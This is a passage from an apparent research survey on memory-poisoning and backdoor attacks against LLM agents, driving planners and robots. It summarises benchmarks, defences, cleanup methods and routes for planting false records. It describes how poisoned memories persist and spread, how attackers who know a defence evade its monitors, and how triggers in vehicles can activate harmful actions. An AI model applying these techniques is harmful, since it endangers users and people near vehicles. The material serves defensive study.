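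Multi-step attacks of this kind succeeded every time against an undefended agent running on GPT-5.1. ShadowMem reduced their success rate to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 17 of its 18 ordinary tasks (94.4%). With a trained judge that reread the whole history instead of the notes, 16.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 77.8% of its tasks. ShadowMem had to be trained, because an untrained version blocked everything.

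In a separate test, the agent repeatedly encountered text from web pages and messages that was meant to redirect it. Without a defence, this attack succeeded in 93–98% of cases on three older or open models, but it never succeeded with ShadowMem.

Wang and colleagues explicitly excluded memory poisoning from their study, so these results do not show that ShadowMem can stop it. ShadowMem would be most likely to stop a poisoned record that makes the agent do something unrelated to the user's request. A false account number in a payment the user did request would be much harder to detect.

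In one successful attack on ShadowMem, the attacker wanted the agent to delete a confidential file and claimed in advance that it was an outdated copy and that the approved version was safe elsewhere. ShadowMem accepted this claim because nothing in the session could confirm or contradict it. A false record from an earlier session could provide the same kind of false justification.

### Costs and attackers who know the defence

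The defences differ greatly in overhead and in how well they withstand an attacker who knows about them. The figures come from separate tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Defence | Added cost | Effect on ordinary work | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Takes 1.16 to 3.65 times as long | Accuracy on short questions up to 7 points lower | Guarantee still holds if few enough records are poisoned |
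| A-MemGuard | About 7,800 tokens instead of 3,600 | Accuracy on medical records between 11.7 points lower and 1.3 higher | FARMA, designed to defeat it, succeeded every time on the medical agent |
| SENTINEL | Less than 1 millisecond per record | No false alarms in 326 records | No significant protection against reworded notes |
| MEMSAD | About 2 milliseconds per record | No false alarms in the main test | 80–100% of poisoned records evaded it |
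| ShadowMem | About 2,700 to 7,000 extra tokens per task | 0 to 3 points fewer tasks completed in the injection test | Up to 25% of multi-step attacks succeeded |

SENTINEL and MEMSAD are fast enough to check every record, but an attacker who knows them can avoid them by changing a few words. They might still be worth running against careless attackers, since they add almost no overhead.

Wang and colleagues tested ShadowMem against increasingly well-informed attackers. The success rate of multi-step attacks rose from 8.3% to 12.5% when the attacker knew ShadowMem's design and instructions. It reached 25% when the attacker was an agent running on GPT-5.5 that could also read ShadowMem's private notes and its reasons for each rejection, and that rewrote the attack after every failure. This attacker never succeeded when it could only plant text in web pages and messages, because the notes still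 held the user's real request for comparison.

RobustRAG's effect on speed and quality depends on the task as well as the method. With the keyword version, a biography took 14.9 seconds to generate instead of 7.7, and its quality score with Mistral fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. For one set of short questions, the time per answer rose from 0.46 to 1.68 seconds on a data-centre processor. Generating the separate answers in parallel can limit the delay, but the keyword version still needs all of them before it can write the final answer.

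These tests covered question-answering, office, medical and shopping agents, where an extra second rarely matters, but a driving planner has much less time. HUDSON's consistency checks with GPT-4 were already too slow for traffic, even though they do not compare stored records. Voting on a fixed list of actions, such as DiLu's five, would be the easiest of these methods to fit into a planner because it needs no second round of writing. It would still require one model call per record, and it would fail whenever poisoned records made up most of the search results.

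## How poisoned memory persists, spreads and is cleaned up

Every defence described so far lets some poisoned records through under some conditions. The damage depends on how long a record stays in use, whether the agent copies its content into new records, and how much of that content anyone can later find and remove.

### Persistence and propagation

A poisoned record persists if the agent keeps retrieving it. It spreads if the agent repeats its false content in new records or adds it to previously harmless ones.

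Suppose an email makes an assistant store a false record that its user wants all invoices copied to an outside address. If the assistant retrieves that record a month later, the poison has persisted. If the assistant then sends an invoice to the address and saves a note about it, the poison has spread. The note accurately describes what the assistant did, and it makes the practice look established.

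In their November 2026 benchmark, MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues compared the memory before and after the session in which the agent first read the attacker's text. They counted poisoned records created or changed in that session as originals, and any that appeared later as propagation.

### One poisoned tool result

MemoryDojo has 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks. Each task is a separate session with a fresh context window, so the attacker's text can affect later tasks only through memory. In 93 sequences, all the tasks belong to one of four settings (office work, travel, banking or Slack). Another 31 mix the four settings, and the last 31 repeat the mixed tasks with a long history of ordinary conversations already in memory.

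The attacker's text appears only once per run, at the end of a single tool result, normally in the first task. It asks for something the user never wanted, such as a $10 transfer to a particular account or a recommendation for a certain hotel. Yang and colleagues then measured what they call reach, the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the text asked.

The attacks began as plain texts, which a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then optimised. The model received a description of how each memory system stores and searches records, tested its drafts on separate practice tasks, and revised them based on where they failed. The table gives the results for agents running on GPT-5.6-Luna in the single-setting sequences, with the plain text first and the optimised text second.

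| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved poison | Later tasks reached | Runs reached at least once | Poisoned retrievals that included newer records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 89.84% → 93.37% | 21.02% → 44.01% | 45.70% → 70.97% | 39.72% → 62.84% |
| Graphiti | 33.43% → 30.61% | 7.76% → 9.31% | 24.73% → 30.11% | 18.15% → 37.33% |
| Letta | 64.88% → 72.21% | 15.30% → 46.26% | 16.67% → 50.54% | 22.72% → 53.52% |
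| Mem0 | 56.70% → 71.65% | 7.90% → 21.02% | 14.52% → 39.78% | 21.89% → 46.06% |
| Memora | 86.18% → 92.81% | 20.38% → 29.76% | 38.71% → 66.67% | 37.65% → 52.28% |

Optimisation helped at a different stage of the attack in each system. Mem0 stored the text in 77% of runs, up from 61%. Letta retrieved the text only slightly more often, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 64% of the tasks where the text was retrieved, up from 24%.

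On every memory system, the optimised texts worked more often in later tasks than in the task where the agent first read them. In that first task, they worked in 4–26% of runs. The plain texts worked more often in the first task than in later ones. A developer who tested the agent only when it first read the texts would therefore underestimate the optimised texts, which were the more effective attack.

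Propagation rose with reach. Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned records together make the instruction look like an established requirement. Causation could also run the other way, since an agent that obeys more often writes more records of having obeyed. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of what the agent saves, so old records aren't copied directly into new ones. An agent that saved its whole context might spread the poison faster.

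### Why Graphiti and Letta differ

Graphiti stored the attacker's text in 98–100% of these runs but retrieved it in only about a third of later tasks. It keeps the full text of each session and extracts a graph of people, things and the relations between them. Its search returns up to ten of those relations and none of the session text. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the attacker's text word for word, but the relations it returned did not mention that text. Graphiti also had the lowest reach with each of the three other models tested.

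This protection is a side effect of the search and may not extend to every attack. MemoryDojo's attackers want the agent to do something, and an instruction is hard to express as a relation between two things. A false statement that a supplier uses a certain bank account would fit the graph much better.

Letta gives the agent a block of core memory before every task, whatever the task is about, and adds search results to it. In one run, the attacker's instruction entered this block in the first session and was still at the top of the agent's memory input before the twentieth session. In the mixed sequences, reach fell on the other four systems as more tasks followed the attack, but on Letta it was still around 15% after more than 30 tasks.

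Because of core memory, the plain text also typically affected either almost all of a Letta run's later tasks or none of them. It reached 15.30% of later tasks across 16.67% of runs, whereas on Memora it reached 20.38% of tasks across 38.71% of runs.

### A memory that is already full

In the last 31 sequences, the memory held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before the attack, and reach was between 0% and 5.32%. These results should be compared with those from the mixed sequences without that history. Reach was already lower in those than in the single-setting sequences because, for example, an instruction about bank transfers seldom fits a task about car hire. In the table, the first figure is without the history and the second is with it.

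| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved poison | Later tasks reached | Runs reached at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 69.99% → 37.98% | 8.24% → 4.66% | 46.77% → 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% → 5.32% | 2.73% → 1.54% | 25.00% → 12.90% |
| Letta | 55.66% → 7.94% | 14.29% → 0% | 37.90% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% → 19.38% | 6.43% → 2.58% | 32.26% → 21.77% |
| Memora | 74.42% → 44.18% | 8.44% → 5.32% | 60.48% → 45.16% |

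The systems stored the poison about as often as before, so the history must have had its effect after storage. On A-Mem and Memora, the genuine records displaced some of the poison from the search results. When a search did return the poison, the agents followed it as often as before, in about 12% of cases.

On Letta, the poison mostly failed to get into core memory. Yang and colleagues think that the existing contents of core memory influence what Letta promotes to it. In a related test that supports this, moving the attack from the start of a single-setting sequence to halfway through reduced its reach on Letta from 46.26% to 6.65%, while its reach on Mem0 rose slightly, from 21.02% to 25.00%.

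A user with a new or recently emptied memory is therefore the easiest target. With a full memory, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs on Memora. Even failed attacks made A-Mem, Graphiti and Mem0 worse at recalling the genuine conversations.

### Procedures that confirm themselves

An agent that refines its own procedures can entrench a bad step without further action by the attacker. Dash and colleagues identified this risk in HERMES's skills.

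Suppose a skill for preparing a monthly report includes a planted step that uploads the report to an outside server. The upload works, so HERMES treats the step as validated. The agent later revises the skill so that the next step gets its link to the report from that server. Removing the upload would now break the skill, and an agent that repairs errors may restore the upload. If the skill's description is broad, the agent will also use the skill for other reports.

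The mistake is in what the agent takes as evidence. A run without an error should change the odds that a step is harmful only by this factor:

$$\frac{P(\text{no error} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{no error} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

A competent attacker plants a step that works as reliably as a genuine one, so the factor is 1. A hundred successful runs then show that the step works but provide no evidence about whether it is safe.

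Dash and colleagues argue for this entrenchment but do not measure it. MPBench tests one later session per attack, so it can show that HERMES follows a poisoned skill but not whether the skill changes over many uses.

A defence that learns can fail in a similar way. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on SED, a system that writes itself a new security policy after observing a harmful sequence of actions. The attacker stages a real attack and leaves SED to write and store a policy in response. The policy blocks the original attack but also causes a lasting loss of availability, meaning that the agent can no longer do some of its legitimate work. Checking only whether the policy stops the attack would not reveal this problem.

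### Attacks that look harmless at each step

A monitor that judges each step separately has trouble catching slow changes. Suppose an assistant may approve payments of up to $100 without asking, and a monitor flags any record that raises this limit by more than 10%. Twenty records that each raise it by 8% would all pass and bring the limit to about $466. Comparing the current limit with the original would reveal the change, but only if the monitor has kept the original.

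Researchers at the University of Regina and the University of Calgary looked for such patterns in 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. One of them describes the work in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation. The study covered four kinds of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. Drift and trigger attacks could pass evaluations of individual steps, and became apparent only when they affected later interactions. Some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next before they took effect, so a lack of further warning signs after the first is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

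The article gives no detection rates and does not name the models or the checks. It supports the case for monitoring an agent over many interactions, but it does not show how much a step-by-step check would miss.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures a gradual attack on memory. Hidden text in emails, code comments and product descriptions plants small false preferences, such as a habit of automating file uploads. None of them contains a harmful instruction. Later the agent gets a request that calls for caution, such as one to post every line of a file online when one line contains a social security number. The stored preferences make posting everything seem normal.

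The table compares this with task injection, in which planted text makes the agent carry out an extra task during its current job. The detector is a small classifier that looks for malicious instructions in tool results. The other defence repeats the user's request at every round. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Task injection: no defence → detector | Memory poisoning: no defence → detector | Memory poisoning with request repeated |
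|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 93.1% → 6.9% | 48.0% → 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3.1 | 86.8% → 35.4% | 34.6% → 30.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% → 12.7% | 63.3% → 31.6% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5% → 2.8% | 51.3% → 38.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% → 13.8% | 67.3% → 55.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 38.8% → 32.7% | 8.1% |

Resistance to injected instructions did not carry over to memory attacks. Claude never carried out an injected task, but false preferences influenced it in 38.8% of cases. The detector stopped most task injections but, except on GPT-4o, few memory attacks. This would be expected of a filter that looks for instructions.

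Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as a monitor and chose harmful tasks that it consistently refused. GPT-5.1's 51.3% is therefore the easiest figure to attribute to the poisoned memory, because the other models might have carried out some of the tasks without it.

### Finding the record and its descendants

Cleaning up starts with finding the record that caused the trouble. One way is to replay the task with each retrieved record left out in turn and see whether the bad action disappears. The influence of record $i$ in a retrieved set $R$ is then

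$$\Delta_i = P(\text{bad action} \mid R) - P(\text{bad action} \mid R \setminus \{i\})$$

*DriftGuard* (2026) notes that this takes one full replay for each of the $K$ retrieved records. An agent that retrieves 20 records, as Mem0 did in MemoryDojo, would need 20 replays of a single task.

Propagation defeats the method if the agent retrieves both the original record and a copy, and either is enough to cause the bad action. Removing one then changes nothing, so both score zero. Removing each possible pair in turn would expose them, but 20 records form 190 pairs. In MemoryDojo's optimised attacks, between 20% and 53% of poisoned retrievals contained both an original and a newer record.

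Tracing is cheaper if the agent has kept a note of which records each new one came from. *MemTX* (2026) stores these links as a graph. When someone retracts a record, the software follows the links to everything derived from it and treats each kind of descendant differently:

- It revokes beliefs.
- It quarantines summaries, user profiles, index entries and shared copies, and marks them for rebuilding from the sources that remain.
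- It marks actions for compensation if they are reversible, and otherwise logs them as effects that nobody can undo.

In the paper's example, a poisoned record lists a customer as eligible for a refund. Revoking the record quarantines the customer profile built on it and flags any refund already paid.

The method repairs only what the links cover, so a summary the agent wrote without recording its sources stays in use. For compensation, MemTX only logs that something must be put right and does not carry out the correction. Developers decide in advance which tools count as reversible, but a refund that was reversible in the morning may have settled by the afternoon.

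### What each repair loses

Deleting a single poisoned record loses almost nothing of value, but it leaves behind any records derived from it. In MemoryDojo's optimised attacks, 37–63% of poisoned retrievals included at least one of these newer records, so deleting only the originals just before those tasks would still have left poison in memory. Deleting them earlier would have worked better, because some of the copies would not yet have existed.

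Deleting a poisoned record along with all the records derived from it removes more of the poison, but also more good material. For example, a summary may combine one false record with ten true ones. If the agent has already discarded the ten true records, nobody can rebuild the summary without the false one.

Rolling back to a snapshot restores the whole store to an earlier date, so it needs no tracing, but it also loses everything the agent has learned since. If an assistant saves 20 records a day and the operator finds the poison after 30 days, rollback would delete about 600 records to remove one record and its copies. The operator also has to know when the poison arrived and have a snapshot from before then. In this example, if snapshots go back only two weeks, all of them contain the poison.

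Expiry deletes records after a fixed time, even if nobody notices the attack. But a poisoned record can still do harm until it expires, and expiry also deletes facts that remain true, such as a user's allergy. Copying weakens expiry further because each copy gets a new expiry date. Under a 60-day limit, an agent that acts on a false preference once a month and saves a note repeating it each time could keep the preference in memory indefinitely.

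Wiping the memory store deletes all the poisoned records, along with all the genuine ones. Judging by MemoryDojo's results, it also makes the next attack easier, because no genuine records are left to compete with the attacker's.

None of these methods reverses what the agent has already done outside its memory, such as an email it sent.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey from October 2026, argues that a claim of recovery should cover only the descendants of a poisoned record that investigators have found. A report on a deletion should therefore list the places and descendants they checked, the tests they ran, any places they could not reach and any traces that remain. The survey also recommends suspending or downgrading a disputed record during the investigation, which does little harm if the record turns out to be genuine.

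### Measured recovery

Researchers have measured recovery far less than attacks. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, examined 435 works on agents with persistent memory. Only 27 offered any way to roll back memory, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. Two benchmarks have since provided some early figures on how often recovery succeeds.

PurgeBench, which *memorywire* (2026) uses to test its own format for memory records, plants 30 poisoned entries in a store and applies a recovery method. The entries include laundered ones, dormant ones and procedures. The score combines the share of poison removed ($ER$), the share of useful memory kept ($UR$) and resistance to the poison coming back ($RR$):

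$$RC = \frac{2 \cdot ER \cdot UR}{ER + UR} \times RR$$

The score is zero if a method does nothing, because $ER$ is then zero, or if it wipes the store, because $UR$ is then zero. A method that removed 90% of the poison, kept 80% of the useful records and scored 0.95 for resistance would get about 0.80.

Content detectors from OWASP, used as a recovery method, scored 0.036. They detect injection patterns and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were plausible false facts. Recovery based on each entry's provenance did best of the methods tested. However, the same researchers developed the benchmark and the record format, and 30 entries is a small sample.

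In MemSecBench, the larger test, Chen and colleagues (a different group from AgentPoison's) asked poisoned agents to repair their own memories. In one example, a supplier's document gives payment details valid until 30 June, and the agent stores them without the date. A good repair removes the outdated payment details and keeps the supplier's other preferences.

The agents received the same neutral request in every case, with no case-specific hint about what was wrong. A repair counted only if the false content was gone or neutralised and every required genuine memory survived. The judge assessed only the final contents of the store, not what the agent said it had deleted. It agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of 500 sampled verdicts.

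Across 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system, 56.1% of successfully poisoned cases ended in such a repair. With the same agent and model, replacing the built-in memory with an external system changed the repair rate by up to 41.3 percentage points.

A user who knew which record was false could give a clearer instruction and might get a better result. On the other hand, each repair started from a copy of the memory made straight after the poisoning, before the agent had acted on the false record or written anything based on it. The repair therefore did not have to find records derived from it through later use. Neither benchmark measures how well an agent recovers after weeks of acting on a poisoned record.

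## Attacks on the experience stores of vehicles and robots

To make a chat assistant retrieve a planted record, an attacker can put a trigger phrase into an email or a document. A driving planner searches its memory with a description of the road that the car's own software writes. When that software fills in a fixed template, as in the agents that Song and colleagues tested, an outsider cannot add a phrase to the description. AgentPoison's tests on Agent-Driver inserted the phrase directly into the description, so they did not show how an attacker would get it there on a real road.

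The attacker can change the scene instead, for example by leaving an object beside the road. For this to work, the car's perception software has to detect the object, the scene description has to include it, and the memory search has to take it into account. Agent-Driver's original search would largely ignore a roadside object, because its first stage leaves out everything around the car. A planted record would reach the second stage only if the car in the record was moving in much the same way as the car under attack. DiLu's search covers other vehicles, but an attacker would have to drive one to influence it.

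Attackers can more easily get text into planners that work from camera images. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model that processes images and text received six camera views and an order to drive ahead. It turned right because a roadside billboard displayed an instruction to do so and an arrow. The test did not involve memory, but if a planner copied such text into its scene description, the text would also become part of the memory query.

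### BALD: a true record and a tampered model

*Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, which Jiao, Xie and colleagues first posted in May 2024, presents three backdoor attacks under the name BALD. All three begin with a language model that the attacker has fine-tuned (trained further) for driving and published on a site such as Hugging Face. Developers have a reason to use the model because it drives better than a general-purpose one, but the same training also makes it take a harmful action when a trigger appears.

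The attack on stored knowledge has two steps, each with its own trigger. The attacker adds a record that accurately describes a specific scene but contains an unusual word. When the car meets a similar scene, the search returns the record, and the word activates the backdoor in the model. The attacker needs limited access to the knowledge store and the ability to query its search, but doesn't need to know how the search works or change anything in the car while it is driving.

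This division makes the attack easier, because in most poisoning attacks the same text has to both rank highly in the search and mislead the model, and these aims can conflict. In BALD, the scene description only has to rank highly, since the word activates the backdoor. Fact-checking the record would not expose the attack, because the record is true.

Jiao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, which are now several generations old. Their search returned only the most similar record. In the motorway simulator that DiLu also uses, the chosen scene was a particular model of red car ahead with its hazard lights on, and the harmful action was a wrong lane change. On nuScenes, the chosen scene was a grey bin, and the harmful action was driving into an obstacle. The last column shows the models' results on ordinary scenes after harmless fine-tuning and after the attacker's fine-tuning.

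| Model | Attack success, motorway simulator | Attack success, nuScenes | nuScenes, once the record was retrieved | nuScenes accuracy: clean model → tampered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 35.5% | 100% | 66% → 66% |
| Llama 2 | 96.8% | 35.5% | 100% | 74% → 80% |
| PaLM 2 | 95.2% | 35.5% | 100% | 84% → 72% |

All three models have the same success rate on nuScenes because the search does not depend on the language model. The search returned the planted record in 35.5% of cases, and the tampered models then took the harmful action every time. Jiao and colleagues attribute the lower retrieval rate to the choice of scene, since a grey bin is much less distinctive than a particular car with its hazard lights on. The search retrieves the record reliably when the scene is rare, but such a scene seldom occurs by chance, so the attacker may have to stage it.

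The record has very little effect without the tampered model. In the set-ups with a knowledge store, the trigger word changed the accuracy of a clean fine-tuned model by at most 4 percentage points. Jiao and colleagues also tried BadChain, an older attack that poisons only the examples in the model's input, and it succeeded in 6% to 48% of cases against fine-tuned models. A BALD attacker therefore has to get both the tampered model and the record into the same car. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, class BALD mainly as a supply-chain attack because the harmful behaviour is already in the model before anyone deploys it.

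An attacker who can supply the model might not need the memory store. Another version of BALD trains the model to react to the scene itself. This attack succeeded in 78% of cases on average, but the model also misbehaved in 2% to 42% of similar scenes that should have been harmless. The advantage of the version with a planted record is that the attacker can later target a new scene by adding another record, without retraining the model.

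Retrieving more records helped the tampered PaLM 2, which mostly behaved correctly when two clean examples accompanied the poisoned one. GPT-3.5 still took the harmful action almost every time, even with ten clean examples. Processing each record separately and counting votes, as RobustRAG does, might work better because the trigger word would appear in only one of eleven model calls, and the tampered model should answer the other ten normally. Jiao and colleagues did not test this.

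### Poisoned examples for a robot's program

Some robots use a language model to write a short program for each command. The model learns the format from a few examples in its input, each pairing a command with a suitable program. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, August 2024) showed how an attacker could exploit these examples.

The attacker supplies both the poisoned examples and a function for the robot's software. The examples teach the model to call this function whenever a command contains one of a few common adverbs. The function's name suggests something harmless, such as slowing down, but its hidden code checks the camera for a particular picture. If the picture is in view, the code makes the vehicle turn towards it and speed up.

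The first physical trials used a JetBot, a small wheeled robot, with GPT-3.5 writing its programs. Six of the twelve examples were poisoned. The robot drove at about 1 km/h in an indoor test area and had to keep to a lane, avoid another vehicle or park. With the picture present, the attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of the 20 trials for each task. Without it, the robot still failed 20% to 25% of the time, so the attack may not have caused some of the failures counted as successes.

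Liu, Zhou and colleagues then tested a pre-release version of a commercial self-driving vehicle on a closed road. They commanded it to go straight slowly and stop behind a cardboard box. The vehicle hit the box in 8 of 10 trials with an A4-sized picture in the scene, and in none without it. The attack failed in two trials because the camera did not recognise the picture at that distance and angle. In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle began to brake, but only in the last half second.

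These trials show that poisoned examples can contribute to a real collision, but they did not test a growing memory. The attacker chose the examples before the robot started, and the robot never added to them. The attack did not have to get past a write function, outrank thousands of genuine records or survive later updates. Half of the examples were poisoned, a far larger share than in AgentPoison's attack on Agent-Driver.

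A simulated test resembled memory retrieval more closely. In a task that required reasoning about pairs of images, a search tool selected examples from the attacker's pool. Of the selected examples, 42% were poisoned, and the attack succeeded in 87.6% of cases. In a related test, adding eight clean examples written by the user lowered the success rate only from 95.2% to 80.6%.

The hidden function probably matters more than the poisoned examples. Five programmers inspected 20 of the generated programs and found nothing suspicious. When they could also read the function's code, they flagged 65% of the programs, taking about 15 minutes on average. An attacker who can install code that controls a vehicle's motors has already defeated its most important protection, and the examples are mainly a way to get that code to run.

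### Objects, movements and altered images as triggers

Other studies have measured how reliably everyday objects can activate backdoors planted through training data. These attacks don't involve retrieving a stored record, so the results apply only to the physical trigger.

Backdoor attacks triggered by physical objects vary widely in their success. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) reports that a red balloon made a tampered driving model accelerate suddenly in 92% of cases, with false activations in 0.3% of real-world data. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), traffic cones used as triggers fooled a lane detector in 57% of 100 images taken on four closed roads. The success rate was lower than in simulation, and adding artificial rain, blur or obstructions reduced it to 45–49%.

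*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (November 2026) tested an attack on a real robot arm. The researchers trained the arm's model on 200 clean demonstrations and 2 poisoned ones for each of four tasks. When an extra blue cup was in view, the arm carried out the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials. It failed its assigned task in 72 of 80 trials with the cup, compared with 32 of 80 without it.

An attack on memory would need the vehicle to detect the trigger and then retrieve the planted record, so the two rates multiply. If the camera recognised the object 80% of the time, as on the self-driving vehicle, and the search then returned the planted record 35.5% of the time, as in BALD's nuScenes test, the record would reach the model in about 28% of attempts ($0.8 \times 0.355$). These rates come from unrelated systems, so the calculation is only an illustration, but a high success rate for either step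 alone can be misleading.

The trigger can also be a movement. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), a particular driving pattern by several other vehicles activates the backdoor. The researchers poisoned 10% to 40% of the training data. Higher shares made the attack more effective but also made the agent drive worse in normal traffic, which would make the tampering easier to notice. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a world model, which predicts the next few video frames from recent ones. A trigger that blends into the scene makes the model omit an approaching rider from its prediction, so a planner that relies on the prediction could treat the road as clear.

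Some agents store images as well as text, and an altered image can corrupt their long-term memory without any false text. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) changed images too slightly for a person to notice, but enough for the agent to interpret them as something else. They tested this attack, called LUCID, on five memory systems for conversational assistants. It succeeded in 61.6% of cases when the earlier conversation had described the original image, and in 58.4% when the image introduced a new topic.

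An attacker using LUCID does not need access to the store or knowledge of the model, but must alter the digital image before the agent receives it. In a car, the attacker might do this by tampering with the software between the camera and the planner. The tests did not include road scenes or objects photographed from a moving vehicle, where changes in light and viewing angle could easily destroy such fine alterations.

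### FuncPoison and the function library

Agent-Driver calls functions to find out what is on the road before it consults its memory. *FuncPoison* (Long and Li, September 2025) attacks the library that holds these functions. The attack adds a malicious function whose description contains a sample call in the format the planner normally uses. The language model tends to copy this format, so it calls the malicious function, which returns false information about the road.

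The model chose a function 18.3% of the time when its description was normal, 34.5% when the description made a misleading claim, and 98% when the description included a sample call.

Long and Li compared the attack with AgentPoison on Agent-Driver, using scenes from nuScenes. They counted an attack as successful if the planned path collided with something or strayed too far from the human driver's path at any point. The last two columns use deviation limits of 3 and 6 metres.

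| Attack | Average distance from human path | Paths that collide | Success, 3 m limit | Success, 6 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 m | 0.25% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentPoison | 8.47 m | 3.56% | 80.6% | 50.6% |
| FuncPoison | 10.52 m | 4.58% | 86.3% | 82.3% |

With the 3-metre limit, 15.5% of scenes counted as successes without an attack, so FuncPoison accounts for about 71 of the 86 percentage points. Fewer than 5% of the paths ended in a collision, so nearly all the successes were large deviations in an open-loop test. On AgentThink, another driving system that calls functions, FuncPoison raised the success rate with the 3-metre limit from 16.3% to 84.2%.

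FuncPoison can affect how the planner uses its memory without changing any stored record. In one version of the attack, the false information passed through Agent-Driver's memory step before reaching the planner. This version succeeded less often at low limits but still caused deviations of more than 20 metres in roughly 30% to 40% of cases. A likely reason is that the false scene description made the search return unsuitable records, although Long and Li did not check which records it returned.

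Long and Li also claim that attacks on memory are easier to detect than FuncPoison, because AgentPoison has to plant "large quantities" of records that a filter could catch. But AgentPoison needed only 20 records on Agent-Driver. Long and Li tested eight defences against FuncPoison but not against AgentPoison, so their experiments cannot show which is easier to detect.

Those defences left FuncPoison's success rate between 78.7% and 86.3%. Most of them reword the prompt, mark where outside text begins and ends, or warn the model to be careful, and none inspects the function library. Agent-Driver's library has just over twenty functions, so a developer could read every description or compare the library with a signed copy. A sample call in a description would be easy to spot. A store of 23,000 records that changes as the car drives is much harder to check this way, so a developer who inspects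 the function library would probably detect FuncPoison more easily than an attack on the store.

### Routes into a vehicle's memory store

AgentPoison and BALD's knowledge attack both require an attacker who can add records to the experience store. The attacker might do this through a shared store, outside data or a software update, or by staging an event for the car to record. Researchers have demonstrated parts of these routes on other systems, but none of the studies described here used one to poison the experience store of a working vehicle.

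| Route | Nearest demonstration | Shown on a vehicle's experience store? |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet-wide sharing | Harmful instructions and actions spreading between robots; false records spreading between users of a shared agent | No |
| Third-party data | Poisoned demonstrations used to train robots | No |
| Software updates | A tampered package for robot software | No |
| Repeated staged scenes | A web agent saving content from an altered page | No |

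Little research has addressed this problem. Of the 58 attack studies on robots and vehicles that Liu, Guo and colleagues collected up to August 2026, only two directly concern context, memory or retrieval, compared with 29 on perception. The two are the attack on robot programs described above and CrossInject, which brings untrusted content into an agent's context through different kinds of input. Liu, Guo and colleagues stress that these counts measure research attention, not how likely an attack is. Another survey, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), warns that poisoned memory could make a robot repeat unsafe physical actions, and uses AgentPoison as its example from driving.

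If many cars use the same store, one false record could affect all of them. The survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues describes InfectBot, in which one compromised robot spreads unsafe actions to others, and another study in which injected instructions spread between robots. MINJA spread false records through a shared memory, but not between vehicles or robots. A large fleet would also contribute many genuine records that compete with the false one, though perhaps none for a rare scene like the one BALD used in the motorway simulator.

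A developer who fills an experience store from a public dataset, as Agent-Driver's developers did, has to trust whoever collected and distributed the data. Poisoning training data has already worked against robots. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) describes a robot arm trained on data that included a few poisoned demonstrations. The arm learned to pick up and place a toy brick normally, but moved to a fixed position whenever a certain word appeared in its instructions.

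If a developer put such demonstrations into an experience store instead, they would affect the robot only when the search returned them. However, they would require no training, and one well-placed record might be enough. The harm need not involve driving. According to *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a poisoned entry could give a robot a false object location, user preference or safety rule, which it would then treat as fact.

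**Software updates.** *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups a robot's memory with its cloud services, communication links and software suppliers, because all of these can be outside the robot. Its examples of supply-chain attacks include a tampered package for SROS2, a set of security tools for the Robot Operating System. An attacker who controlled an update could write directly to the memory store, as AgentPoison assumes, or deliver both the model and the record that BALD needs. The same attacker could also change the driving software itself, so poisoning the memory would make sense mainly to avoid notice, if the manufacturer checked its code more carefully than its stored drives.

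**Repeated staged scenes.** An attacker could plant misleading experiences by staging scenes on the road, without access to the car's software. An accomplice could brake to make room each time the target car cut in too closely, and a planner like DiLu might then save the dangerous manoeuvre several times as a good example. Signatures and provenance labels would not reveal a problem, because every record would be genuine. Lin and colleagues describe a similar attack on web agents, called eTAMP, in which the attacker only alters a page that the agent visits during normal work.

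Jia and Li found that the choice of practice drives can greatly change how often a planner crashes, which makes this attack plausible, at least for a weak planner. An attacker on a real road would have much less control than a researcher in a simulator. The accomplice would have to meet the same car, or others in its fleet, several times in similar conditions. The planner would then have to save the right moments and later retrieve them ahead of its genuine records. A planner that simulates the alternatives before it stores a record, as XMind does, would be harder to mislead, because the simulated traffic would not always make room for the car.

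## Why errors cost more in vehicles and robots, and what limits them

When a chat assistant retrieves a false record, it usually produces text that a person reads before acting on it, but a driving planner uses such a record to control a heavy vehicle near other people.

A false record in the memory of a vehicle or robot can cause an injury that nobody can undo. Deleting the record after a crash protects only people who might be harmed later. By contrast, if a false record makes an assistant pay a refund, the company can ask for the money back.

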